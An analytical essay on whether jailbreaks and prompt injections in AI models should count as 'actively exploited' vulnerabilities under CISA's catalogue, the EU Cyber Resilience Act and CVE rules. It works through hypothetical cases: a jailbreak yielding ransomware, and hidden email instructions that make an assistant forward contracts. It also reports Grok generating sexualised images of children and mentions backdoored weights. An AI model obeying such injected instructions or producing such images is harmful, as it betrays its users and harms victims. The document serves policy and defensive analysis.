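# What should count as an actively exploited flaw in an AI model

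## What "exploited" means in software security, and what a model flaw is

In computer security, an actively exploited vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers are already using against targets that haven't consented. Security staff distinguish these flaws from the far larger number that attackers could use but, as far as anyone knows, have not, which helps them decide what to repair first. The distinction also has legal consequences, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026.

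AI models also have flaws. With the right wording, people can get a chatbot to help with things its developer trained it to refuse, and some of those people mean harm. The term "actively exploited" is awkward to apply to these flaws because security engineers developed it for defects in ordinary code, and models fail differently.

### From bug to break-in

WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites. On 17 July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed wp2shell, a pair of flaws in WordPress's core code that together let anyone without an account run commands on the server behind a site. This made wp2shell a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that is present on every site with the affected code, whether or not anyone ever exploits it. At that point, there was no publicly known exploitation.

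Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that within hours, people had posted programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that carried out the attack. Such a program is called a proof of concept. It demonstrates, without attacking anyone, that a flaw can be exploited. Scanning followed, meaning automated searches of the internet for servers that might be vulnerable. Scanning is reconnaissance and harms nobody by itself.

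An attack is attempted when someone sends the exploit to a particular server without the owner's permission, and it succeeds if the attacker's commands run. It fails if the owner has already installed the fix. Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, had run the whole attack on its own machines and knew what traces it left. It soon saw the same traces on customers' machines, which suggests that attacks had succeeded there. Within days, according to F5 Labs, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA counts both attempted and successful attacks as exploitation for the catalogue, but not scanning, research or proofs of concept.

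Much of the evidence for exploitation comes from decoys. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes how VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, put vulnerable copies of a medical records system online in seven countries. Attackers arrived within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their public ID numbers on 8 November, and over 23 days they made more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. They stole database passwords and installed back doors. Under CISA's definitions, even these break-ins count only as attempts, because a decoy holds no real target's information. As of 4 December, none of the OpenEMR flaws were in the KEV catalogue, so a flaw can be under attack every day without being officially listed as exploited.

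### The exploited few

By mid-November 2026, the public record held more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) puts the count at 100,222 on 13 November. It also gives 1,363 entries for the year in VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, equal to about 1.4% of that count. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 17,223 new records for November alone, more than for January, February and March together.

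Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, got the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly learned were under attack in the first half of the year by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Epoch AI counts 34,903 published flaws for that period, which does give 1.4%. This is not the chance that a new flaw gets exploited, because some of the 495 date from earlier years and some flaws published in 2026 will come under attack later. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* gives a figure closer to that chance. It reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or 1%, though that count can only grow.

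Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, declines to calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, because many more organisations are now allowed to issue vulnerability numbers, which raises the published total regardless of what attackers do. This seems right as a warning about trends. Garrity's ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% as the number of reports grew, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed (roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, against comparable counts of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024). A defender who knows which flaws attackers are using can still put nearly everything else in a slower queue.

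Proofs of concept are a poor substitute for knowing which flaws attackers have used. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, over twenty times the number that attackers are known to have used that year. Many supposed proofs of concept are worthless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, notes that his team rejects GitHub postings most often because they contain no exploit code. But when attackers do use a public proof of concept, they act quickly. Cornelißen cites the security firm CrowdStrike's observation that 88% of such attacks began within 48 hours of publication.

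Whether a flaw counts as "known exploited" also depends on who is looking. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

### How a vulnerability gets its number

Defenders can share information about a flaw only if they agree which flaw they mean. To identify it, they use its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, the standard public number for a known software vulnerability. CISA sponsors the CVE programme and MITRE, a US non-profit, operates it, but other organisations assign most of the numbers. Software makers, open-source projects, research groups and firms that run bug bounties, among others, can become numbering authorities for an agreed set of products.

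Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the numbering authority whose scope best covers it, usually the product's maker. If the authority decides that the report describes a vulnerability, it reserves a number and publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. It can later mark the record as rejected if the number should no longer be used. If the maker is not a numbering authority, MITRE typically assigns the number as the authority of last resort.

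The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) leave much to judgment, and two of the rules matter for AI. First, when deciding whether a report describes one vulnerability or several, a CNA should consider whether engineers could fix each part independently. Second, a CNA should not normally count a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific defect.

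According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the KEV catalogue lists flaws that have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so that defenders can deal with them first. The identifier alone does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

### How developers build and protect a hosted model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Engineers generally cannot tell from the weights how the model will respond to a given request. To answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, the system picks one, and the process repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

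A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and customers send text in and get text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, and the developer cannot recall or monitor the copies.

Developers use several safeguards against harmful use of hosted models. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, describes four for Claude Fable 5. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, check requests or outputs and block those that look harmful. Access controls limit who can use what. Offline monitoring reviews past usage and can lead the developer to close an account.

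Anthropic chooses where Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers draw the line, and it wants them to block ransomware and allow debugging. Some work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, falls in between because attackers and defenders both do it. Anthropic blocks many probably innocent requests in this range to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this range the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which catches more misuse but also turns away more legitimate users.

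A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock one minor thing, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In either case the attacker is the user, who may well be a paying customer. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these make the model act against the user. The danger grows with agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for instance to run code or send messages. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction produces bad text, but an agent with access to someone's mailbox might send the contents to a stranger.

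All of these work through a model flaw, a property of an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone get behaviour the developer tried to prevent. Model flaws are different from ordinary bugs in the software around models, though headlines often use "AI vulnerabilities" for both. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, but these are bugs in tools for building models or connecting them to other systems, and they have CVE identifiers like other software bugs.

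### A place in the code, or a tendency

A bug such as wp2shell is in particular lines of code. The maker removes it by changing those lines and releasing a new version, a fix called a patch. A site owner can then tell from the version number whether the site still has the flaw.

A model flaw is usually a tendency to give a forbidden answer with some probability. It is spread through the weights or the classifier's boundary rather than confined to one place, and many different wordings may trigger it. If one wording works on a fraction *p* of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts *p* to 0.1%, that chance drops to about 10%, but a thousand tries bring it back to 63%. The cut still helps, because a thousand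 tries take longer and are easier for monitoring to notice, but it is a mitigation, meaning that it makes exploitation harder or rarer without removing the flaw.

Checking the repair is also harder. If testers try the old wording 1,000 times after a change and it never works, they can say with 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, that its true success rate is below about 0.3%, but they have learned little about wordings they did not try. Anthropic makes provision for jailbreaks with "no near-term mitigation", where the technique relies on a fundamental capability of the model.

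Counting model flaws has the same problem. Suppose ten wordings defeat a classifier, and retraining it stops seven of them and weakens the other three. The CVE rule about independent fixes doesn't clearly determine how many flaws there were.

This contrast has exceptions. Some software bugs can be exploited only once in many tries, because they depend on the exact timing of two operations. And some safeguards fail because of a programming mistake, such as one that leaves a classifier switched off for one group of users. Engineers can find and patch that mistake as they would any other software bug.

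Software flaws and model flaws also differ in who can see an attack. Anyone can run a decoy WordPress site to watch for attacks, and by Garrity's count, 79 different sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. Conversations with a hosted model pass through its operator's systems, and usually only the developer can search those records for attacks. Outsiders may find the results, such as a piece of malware, without being able to tell which model helped write it or how.

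### What the label sets off

Calling a flaw "actively exploited" can trigger obligations that calling it exploitable does not. In the EU, it starts the countdown to a reporting deadline under the CRA. In the United States, it can force a repair. A June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, requires federal agencies to fix flaws by deadlines that depend partly on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue (CISA, 2026). The shortest deadline, as Cornelißen notes, is three days, and comes with a forensic check for attackers who got in before the fix.

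It also alarms people, which is partly the purpose in software, because alarmed administrators install the patch. Customers of a hosted model have no patch to install, so a public notice that a certain jailbreak works may do more to inform other attackers than to protect anyone, at least until the developer has some mitigation in place.

The developer can withdraw a model from everyone at once, which the maker of installed software generally cannot do. Anthropic's announcement that it had "re-deployed" Fable 5 implies that the model had been out of service, at least for some users. CISA gives agencies roughly equivalent advice, which is to take a product off the network when no update can fix it. Applying that advice literally to model flaws would take a great many models offline and disrupt the work of everyone who uses them for something harmless.

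## Testing a model flaw against the definitions used for software

Companies that must decide whether a software flaw is "actively exploited" mostly use two definitions, the one CISA uses to decide what goes into the KEV catalogue and the one in the CRA. Officials wrote both with ordinary software in mind. Read literally, they probably don't cover a jailbreak, though this is uncertain, and they mostly do cover a prompt injection.

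### CISA's three criteria

The three criteria are a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA uses the word "exploitable" to describe how easy a flaw would be to exploit, which it considers useful for judging severity but does not use as a criterion.

For the evidence criterion, CISA defines active exploitation as the "execution of malicious code" by an actor on a system "without permission of the system owner". It treats "exploited" and "under active exploitation" as synonyms, so a flaw qualifies even if the attack ended long ago.

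CISA's definition requires malicious code to run, but the rules that follow it also count attempts in which the code never runs, for instance because the target isn't vulnerable. CISA's summary is probably a better guide to what it cares about, which is that the actor meant to succeed and the attack took place "in the wild".

An older article, SecurityWeek's *CISA Clarifies Criteria for Adding Vulnerabilities to 'Must Patch' List*, describes how CISA checks evidence. CISA's analysts accept what a product's maker reports in its own security advisories. They trace claims in the press or in research papers back to the original source, and they buy data from threat-intelligence firms, including records from decoys. If they doubt a claim, they leave the flaw off the list until better evidence turns up.

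CISA has reworded the criterion about remedies. Its older page requires a "clear remediation action", such as installing the maker's update, although SecurityWeek reports that a workaround or mitigation could also meet this criterion. In May 2026, CISA released a new form for nominating flaws, and each nominated flaw must have "clear mitigation guidance" (CISA, 2026). CISA repeated that phrase in a bulletin on 18 June (CISA, 2026).

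Binding Operational Directive 26-04 came between the two, on 10 June, so the new wording predates it. According to ExecutiveGov, the directive revoked two earlier ones, including the 2021 directive behind the catalogue. CISA kept the catalogue, and its *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a repair on whether the flaw is listed there, whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they gain. CISA mentioned no new definition of exploitation when it announced the directive, and in October it was still applying the rule that attempts count.

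### The PHP flaws of October 2026

That rule mattered for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The flaws let anyone run commands on an unpatched server without logging in. On 21 October, CISA urged organisations to patch immediately but had not yet observed any exploitation (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*).

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaw, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. A day later, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, quoted Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck, who called many of the exploits in circulation "garbage and nonfunctional". These exploits worked in laboratory conditions but failed on normally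 configured servers, which randomise where programs sit in memory. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel noted that some companies reporting "exploitation" meant skilled attackers going after chosen targets, while others meant people sending broken code across the whole internet, and Hutchins had seen evidence only of the broken code.

Amazon found exploitation attempts in its records dating back to 17 October, before the flaws were public. If Amazon was right, attackers had been exploiting the flaws, in CISA's sense of the word, for four days before CISA said it had observed no exploitation. A flaw's official status can lag behind its exploitation because evidence may reach the agency late.

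SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, of the AI search company Perplexity, then recorded 35 cases in which attackers got a working command line on decoy servers. Karimi had configured the decoys to favour the attackers, so the result is weak evidence about typical servers. As of the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real target, and there was no mass exploitation.

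CISA added both flaws to the catalogue that evening. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency declined to describe the exploitation it had seen, and that a spokesperson pointed to the rule that attempts count as well as successes. Under that rule, the listing was justified whether or not CISA knew of a victim.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log from a company that runs decoy sensors, shows 209,276 exploitation attempts by 28 October but only two successes, both from the same address. These figures do not give a success rate for real servers, because GreyNoise could confirm a success only on sensors it had left vulnerable.

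Reports of real victims were less dependable. Sophos had withdrawn one. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but withdrew the link when it could not confirm that the attackers had used them to get in. On 28 October, two days after the flaws entered the catalogue, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked attackers had used them in a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls and led to the network breach.

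### The EU's definition

Article 3(42) of the CRA treats a vulnerability as actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that someone malicious "has exploited it" in a system whose owner had not permitted this. The European Union (2026) also relies on this definition in its rules on when authorities may delay passing on a report. The definition is close to CISA's, but it doesn't mention code, requires malice, and has no separate rule that attempts count as exploitation.

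Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, help in interpreting the articles but do not create obligations of their own. Recital 68, as reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 68*, describes the cases in question as those where a manufacturer establishes that a security breach affecting its users or anyone else has "resulted from a malicious actor making use of a flaw" in its product. The recital's example is a weakness in how a product identifies and authenticates people.

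The same recital excludes flaws discovered without malicious intent, through good-faith testing, from mandatory reporting. That exclusion can't sensibly continue once a malicious actor exploits the flaw. If a tester reports a jailbreak on Monday and a criminal uses it on Thursday, the jailbreak is actively exploited from Thursday, even though the tester found it first.

The two definitions give different results for the PHP flaws. The answers in the CRA column below follow from the wording of the article and the recital.

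| Event | CISA's catalogue | CRA, Article 3(42) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone scans the internet for unpatched servers | Does not count | Does not count |
| Researchers build a working exploit and try it on their own machines | Does not count | Does not count |
| An attacker sends the exploit to a server that is already patched | Counts, as an attempt | Probably does not count, since the attacker has not exploited anything |
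| An attacker gets a command line on a decoy | Counts, as an attempt | Unclear |
| An attacker uses the flaw to break into a company's firewall | Counts | Counts |

The decoy is hard to classify under the CRA. The article's wording covers it, because the attacker has exploited the flaw and the owner, though hoping for an attack, has not permitted one. Recital 68 suggests otherwise, because it describes a breach that affects somebody, and a decoy holds nobody's data. The article is the binding text, so a cautious manufacturer would probably report the flaw.

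According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), the German cybersecurity agency BSI said in a September webinar that a flaw with a published exploit does not count as actively exploited if nobody has observed it being exploited.

Where the exploitation happens also matters. ScanDog's *CRA Reporting*, a security vendor's guide, takes the definition to cover exploitation anywhere, even if nobody has attacked the manufacturer itself. That seems right for a manufacturer's own product, but the European Commission's guidance, as Schutzwerk summarises it, is narrower for third-party components. The manufacturer has to establish whether its product contains the vulnerable code, and whether attackers can reach and are exploiting the code there. A company that sells firewalls containing PHP does not have to report merely because someone has broken into a PHP website.

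The sources also differ on whether the exploitation must be ongoing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform through which manufacturers report. Its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* describes reportable flaws as those known to be "currently exploited", and cites Article 3(42). But the article's wording is "has exploited", and it doesn't require the attacks to continue.

The difference between the factsheet's wording and the article's hardly matters for a bug that thousands of people attack for months. It could matter a great deal for a hosted model, because the developer may discover one abusive customer, close the account and block the prompt wording in a single afternoon. The exploitation would then be over before anyone had filed a report, so it would not count under the factsheet's wording, but it would still count under the article's, which covers exploitation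 that has already happened. The factsheet is only a summary of the law, so a developer that didn't report because of the word "currently" would be taking a risk.

### A jailbreak, phrase by phrase

Suppose a customer with a paid account uses a jailbreak to make a hosted model write ransomware, and runs the ransomware on a hospital's computers. Suppose also that the developer finds the conversation and can link it to the attack, so there is enough evidence that the jailbreak was used.

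CISA's definition begins with malicious code. Attackers can exploit ordinary software by sending it input, so a prompt isn't ruled out just because it is text. The attacker who broke into GreyNoise's decoys sent nine web requests each time. The requests led to code execution because the web server then started a command line and ran the attacker's commands. After a jailbreak, the developer's servers keep running the same program. They produce text that the developer tried to prevent, but they don't run the attacker's text as a program.

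The ransomware is malicious code, but it runs on the hospital's computers, and the model was never on the hospital's network. If the attacker got in through an unpatched mail server, the mail server has the flaw that belongs in the catalogue.

This reading of "malicious code" may be too literal. The flaw that CISA added to the catalogue on 18 June was a missing authentication check in Splunk Enterprise, a product for searching computer records. Attackers can often exploit that type of flaw just by making a request that the product should have refused, and that is also a fair description of a jailbreak. If the "malicious code" requirement were the only obstacle, a jailbreak could perhaps meet the definition.

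Whether the attacker had permission is harder to decide, because the system belongs to the developer or its cloud partner, and the attacker is a customer whom the developer has invited to send prompts. Permission to use a system normally has limits, though, so having an account doesn't settle the question. For example, a web host's customer has an account, but the host hasn't permitted them to use a bug in the control panel to read other customers' files.

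The developer's usage policy, which may forbid using the model to make malware, could set the limit of permission. If any breach of the policy removes permission, then every customer who misuses the model lacks permission, even where no flaw is involved. For example, a fraudster who asks for a polite business letter and sends it to victims has broken the policy, even though the model did nothing that its safeguards should have stopped. The fraudster would still not be exploiting a vulnerability, because there isn't one. But the permission requirement would become almost redundant, and developers could expand or shrink a legal category by editing their terms of service.

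On a narrower reading, permission depends on the safeguards. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests and put a classifier in front of it, and the customer deliberately got around both, much as the web host's customer got around the control panel. Someone who crafts a jailbreak therefore lacks permission. Someone who simply asks for ransomware and gets it is a doubtful case, because that person broke the rules but did not have to get around a safeguard. The narrower reading seems better, but neither CISA's criteria nor Article 3(42) mentions account holders, so a developer that adopts it is making its own judgment.

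Some cases are clearer. A tester the developer has invited to attack the model has permission. So does anyone who downloads an open-weight model and jailbreaks the copy on their own computer, because they own the system. This is not exploitation under either definition, even if the model then writes the same ransomware. If the same person jailbreaks a company's customer-service chatbot built on the same weights, the company owns the system and has not given permission.

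The two definitions give different results for hobbyists. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model for amusement or to show off to friends intends to succeed and is not doing security research, so CISA's rules would seem to include them. The CRA requires a malicious actor, and these motives are hard to call malicious.

The CRA avoids the difficulty about code, but recital 68 raises another because it describes a security breach. The hospital has suffered one, and the recital covers people other than the manufacturer's users. It is debatable, though, whether the breach "resulted from" the flaw in the model. It may have, in a loose causal sense, if the attacker could not have written the ransomware alone. But Article 3(42) refers to exploitation in a system without its owner's permission, and the recital's example is weak authentication, which lets an intruder into the product itself. Here the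 attacker was a customer who exploited a flaw in the developer's system and then broke into the hospital's.

Causation would also be difficult to prove. Palo Alto Networks could not establish that the intruders at the European agency had come in through PHP, and proving that an attacker needed a model's help is presumably harder. When a jailbreak produces a script for a telephone scam, there may be no security breach at all.

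CISA's other two criteria, a CVE identifier and a remedy, are also hard to meet. The rules for CVE identifiers discourage assigning one to a way around an imperfect detection technique, which is what many jailbreaks are. The developer can retrain its classifier, and "mitigation guidance" is easier to provide than a complete repair. But the catalogue is meant to tell organisations what to do about products they use, and the customers of a hosted model can't retrain anything. They could stop using the model, but that wouldn't help the hospital. Guidance would be more useful for an open-weight model, since a company that runs its own copy can add a filter.

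### A prompt injection, phrase by phrase

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and send email. An attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward recent contracts to an outside address. The assistant forwards them.

Here the attacker clearly lacks the company's permission to direct the assistant. The company owns the mailbox, and it authorised the assistant to act for the employee. Anyone may email the company, but that does not permit them to control the assistant, just as being allowed to visit a public website does not permit someone to take over its server.

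The case also fits the CRA's requirements. The attacker is malicious, and the contracts have left the company, which is a breach affecting a user of the product. The breach resulted directly from the attacker's use of the flaw, without a separate break-in. Recital 68 describes a very similar situation.

CISA's phrase "malicious code" still does not quite fit, because the hidden text is ordinary language. But the assistant carried it out as an instruction, on the victim's own system and with the victim's access. If the assistant can also run commands on a computer, the hidden text might make it run the attacker's commands, and then the phrase applies literally.

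The company can also mitigate the flaw by disconnecting the assistant from the mailbox or requiring an employee's approval before any message goes out. These steps don't fix the flaw, since the model may still obey the next hidden instruction it reads, but CISA could direct an agency to take them.

If the assistant reads the hidden text and ignores it, CISA's rules would still count the attempt as exploitation, but the CRA would not. An attacker can easily plant hidden instructions on a web page, and many different assistants may read it. If every failed attempt counts, almost any assistant that browses the web could be "actively exploited" almost permanently, and the label would not help anyone decide what to fix first. Attempts on PHP were just as indiscriminate, but an administrator could install the patch and stop worrying about them.

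### Which models the CRA covers

A flaw that satisfies Article 3(42) creates a duty only if it is in a "product with digital elements". Under the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), this means a software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. Processing counts as remote data processing if it happens at a distance, uses software that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for, and is needed for one of the product's functions.

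The Commission's guidance on the CRA, C(2026) 5252 of 27 July 2026, is not binding but shows how the Commission reads the law. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software counts as a product only if the user downloads it, installs it or otherwise receives it to operate. Remotely run software "regularly" falls outside this definition. Orrick also reports that the guidance notes a possible overlap with the EU's AI Act. It says the Commission may address how the two laws interact in later guidance, so for now a model developer has to work from the general rules.

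The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does not normally cover a model that people reach only through a web browser, because such a model is a service. Recital 12 refers cloud services to a separate cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, which applies to medium-sized and larger providers.

A hosted model falls under the CRA when its developer also makes an app that cannot work without it. A phone or desktop app is a product, and if it sends every prompt to the company's own model, that model counts as remote data processing and is covered along with the app. Recital 11 gives a similar example, a mobile app that needs an interface or database from the manufacturer's own service. According to Schutzwerk's account of the guidance, the function that depends on the remote software need not be the product's main one, and the manufacturer's software can run on somebody else's servers.

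In February, DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) emphasised core functionality and suggested that an online chat function for financial questions might be ancillary and therefore not covered. That argument looks weaker now that the guidance is final.

The CRA treats the developer's website as a service outside its scope and the developer's app as a product within it, even though both may send prompts to the same weights on the same servers. If an attacker exploits the model through the website, the developer could argue that nobody has exploited the product. A regulator could reply that the product contains the same flaw and that the developer now has evidence that someone has exploited it. The general rules don't clearly resolve this disagreement.

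When one company's app calls another company's model, the model is usually not part of the app, because the app's maker neither designed it nor took responsibility for its design. Schutzwerk treats a third party's generic storage service the same way. The app's maker must still assess the risks of depending on the model.

A downloadable model looks like a product, or at least a software component, because the user receives it and runs it, although one could dispute whether a file of weights is software without the program that runs it. The CRA applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it covers a company that sells its weights but not one that gives them away with no intention of earning anything from them. Many cases will fall in between, because recital 15 treats an intention to monetise as a possible sign of commercial activity, for instance where free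 software is a platform for selling other services.

A model described as "open" may not be free and open-source software under the CRA, which requires openly shared source code and a licence to use, modify and redistribute it. A developer can publish a model's weights without providing these. Open-source software stewards have lighter duties, but ENISA's factsheet lists them among those who must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that they are involved in a product's development.

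The legal consequences of the contract theft could therefore depend on how the employee opened the assistant. If it came as an app from the company that developed the model, that company would probably have to send the authorities an early warning. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadline as 24 hours after the company becomes aware of the exploitation. If the employee used the assistant only in a browser, and no app existed, the CRA would probably not require a report.

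## Deciding whether there is a flaw, and naming it

Before a developer can report that criminals are exploiting a flaw, it has to work out whether there is one and what it is. People do plenty of harm with AI models that are working as intended.

### Four kinds of case

In the most familiar case, the developer trained the model to refuse a request, or put a classifier in front of the model, and a user found a wording that bypassed the safeguard. This is a model flaw, and if the user wanted the answer for a crime, they have exploited it.

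Sometimes a model has no safeguard to bypass, so a user can ask plainly for something the developer forbids and get it. This is also a model flaw, but there is no clever prompt for a researcher to report or the developer to block.

A model can also work as its developer intended while helping someone with bad intentions, such as a fraudster who wants a polite business letter. This isn't a flaw in the model. The developer can close the user's account and might describe the case in a published enforcement report on misuse and banned accounts.

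Finally, the fault may lie in ordinary software around the model. If a bug in a chat website lets one customer read another's conversations, the established practice for software flaws applies unchanged.

An investigator can classify a new case by asking what would have prevented the harm. If correcting the surrounding code would have prevented it, the flaw is a software bug. If an existing safeguard should have caught the request, someone bypassed that safeguard. If the developer would have had to build a new safeguard, the flaw is a missing safeguard. If preventing the harm would have required turning away many legitimate customers too, the user probably misused a permitted capability.

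Some cases are still hard to classify, such as when a user falsely claims to be a security tester with permission to attack a network, and the model helps. If the developer offers that help only to people who state such a purpose, the lie bypassed a safeguard, though a weak one. If the model would have helped anyone, there was no bypass. The investigator can check by sending the request without the lie several times, because the model's responses may vary.

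Deciding whether there is a flaw is even harder when an attacker asks for twenty harmless pieces of code and assembles them into malware. Since each answer was permitted, there is a flaw only if the developer had set out to catch that pattern across requests, and outsiders may have no way of knowing that.

### Grok and the missing safeguard

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people with simple text prompts. They used it, without needing a jailbreak, to undress children and put them in sexualised positions. Ordinary photos posted online were enough, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

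Vergnolle puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. This is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images.

*Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) quotes X's warning to "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content", which blames users and treats the affair as misuse of a permitted capability. The UK regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X itself in January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato sought a court order that would make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Such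 an order makes sense only if the fault lies at least partly in what xAI failed to build.

X's position is hard to accept when the images are of children. Grok could have refused to undress people in photos without much inconvenience to anyone with a legitimate purpose. X's warning shows that the company had forbidden illegal images, so Grok was producing something the company, at least officially, meant to prevent.

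Sexualised images of adults are a harder case, because a developer might permit some of them. Defining a model flaw as behaviour that the developer set out to prevent has a weakness here, because the developer that forbids the least has the fewest flaws. The EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, in effect since the start of December 2026, reduces the problem for this kind of image, since a developer can hardly claim to permit what the law bans.

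The rules of the CVE Program suggest a more general remedy. They define a vulnerability partly by whether it allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit" security policy, so a product can have a vulnerability even if its maker never wrote a policy. Under the rules, numbering authorities should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly where the resulting behaviour would surprise users. A lack of common defences against floods of traffic may also count, though the flooding itself does not. By analogy, if most image generators refuse to undress people in photos, one that complies has a flaw, even if its terms of service allow such images.

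Evidence that people were exploiting Grok's flaw was unusually easy to find, because users posted the images on X. It was harder to tell when they stopped. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. Leaving them up is a failure of moderation, but they could have been made in January. To show that the safeguard was still missing, someone would need images that Grok made after the pledge.

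### How the CVE Program treats AI

The CVE Program has no objection in principle to numbering model flaws. In April 2024, the CVE Program (2024) recorded that workshop participants had worked through examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and saw no reason not to assign numbers to those found in large language models. That October, the CVE Program (2024) presented its new technology-neutral rules at a workshop for numbering authorities. Under those rules, an authority must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on whether a product uses AI.

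Agreeing on which AI flaws qualify has been harder. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, heard that a working group on AI was drafting a position. Two weeks later the CVE Program (2025) noted that the group had surveyed its members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The programme does not appear to have published the playbook.

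Without it, numbering authorities have to rely on the general rules, which never mention jailbreaks. The most relevant rule changed in August 2026. Under the CVE Program's 2024 wording, a way around a detection system was not normally a vulnerability unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and failed to do so. A developer that advertised a classifier for bioweapons requests might therefore have had to accept a jailbreak of it as a vulnerability. The current wording replaces that example with detection techniques that are fundamentally ineffective or have a specific defect. A classifier that stops most attacks but misses some fits neither description, so the case for giving most jailbreaks a number is now weaker.

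Other rules favour assigning a number. If a product's maker decides that a vulnerability exists, other authorities should agree, so a developer can settle the matter by conceding that there is one. An authority that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If the maker won't assign a number to a flaw that is already public, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the programme must decide whether there is a vulnerability. A researcher with a jailbreak that a developer has dismissed could use that route, though the rule on imperfect detection would still count against assigning a number.

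NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving CVE numbers to AI models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, would ask whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. It thinks the answer to both is nearly always no, since practically every model is open to the same families of attack. The one possible exception is a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, because then a particular file of weights is compromised and users can avoid it.

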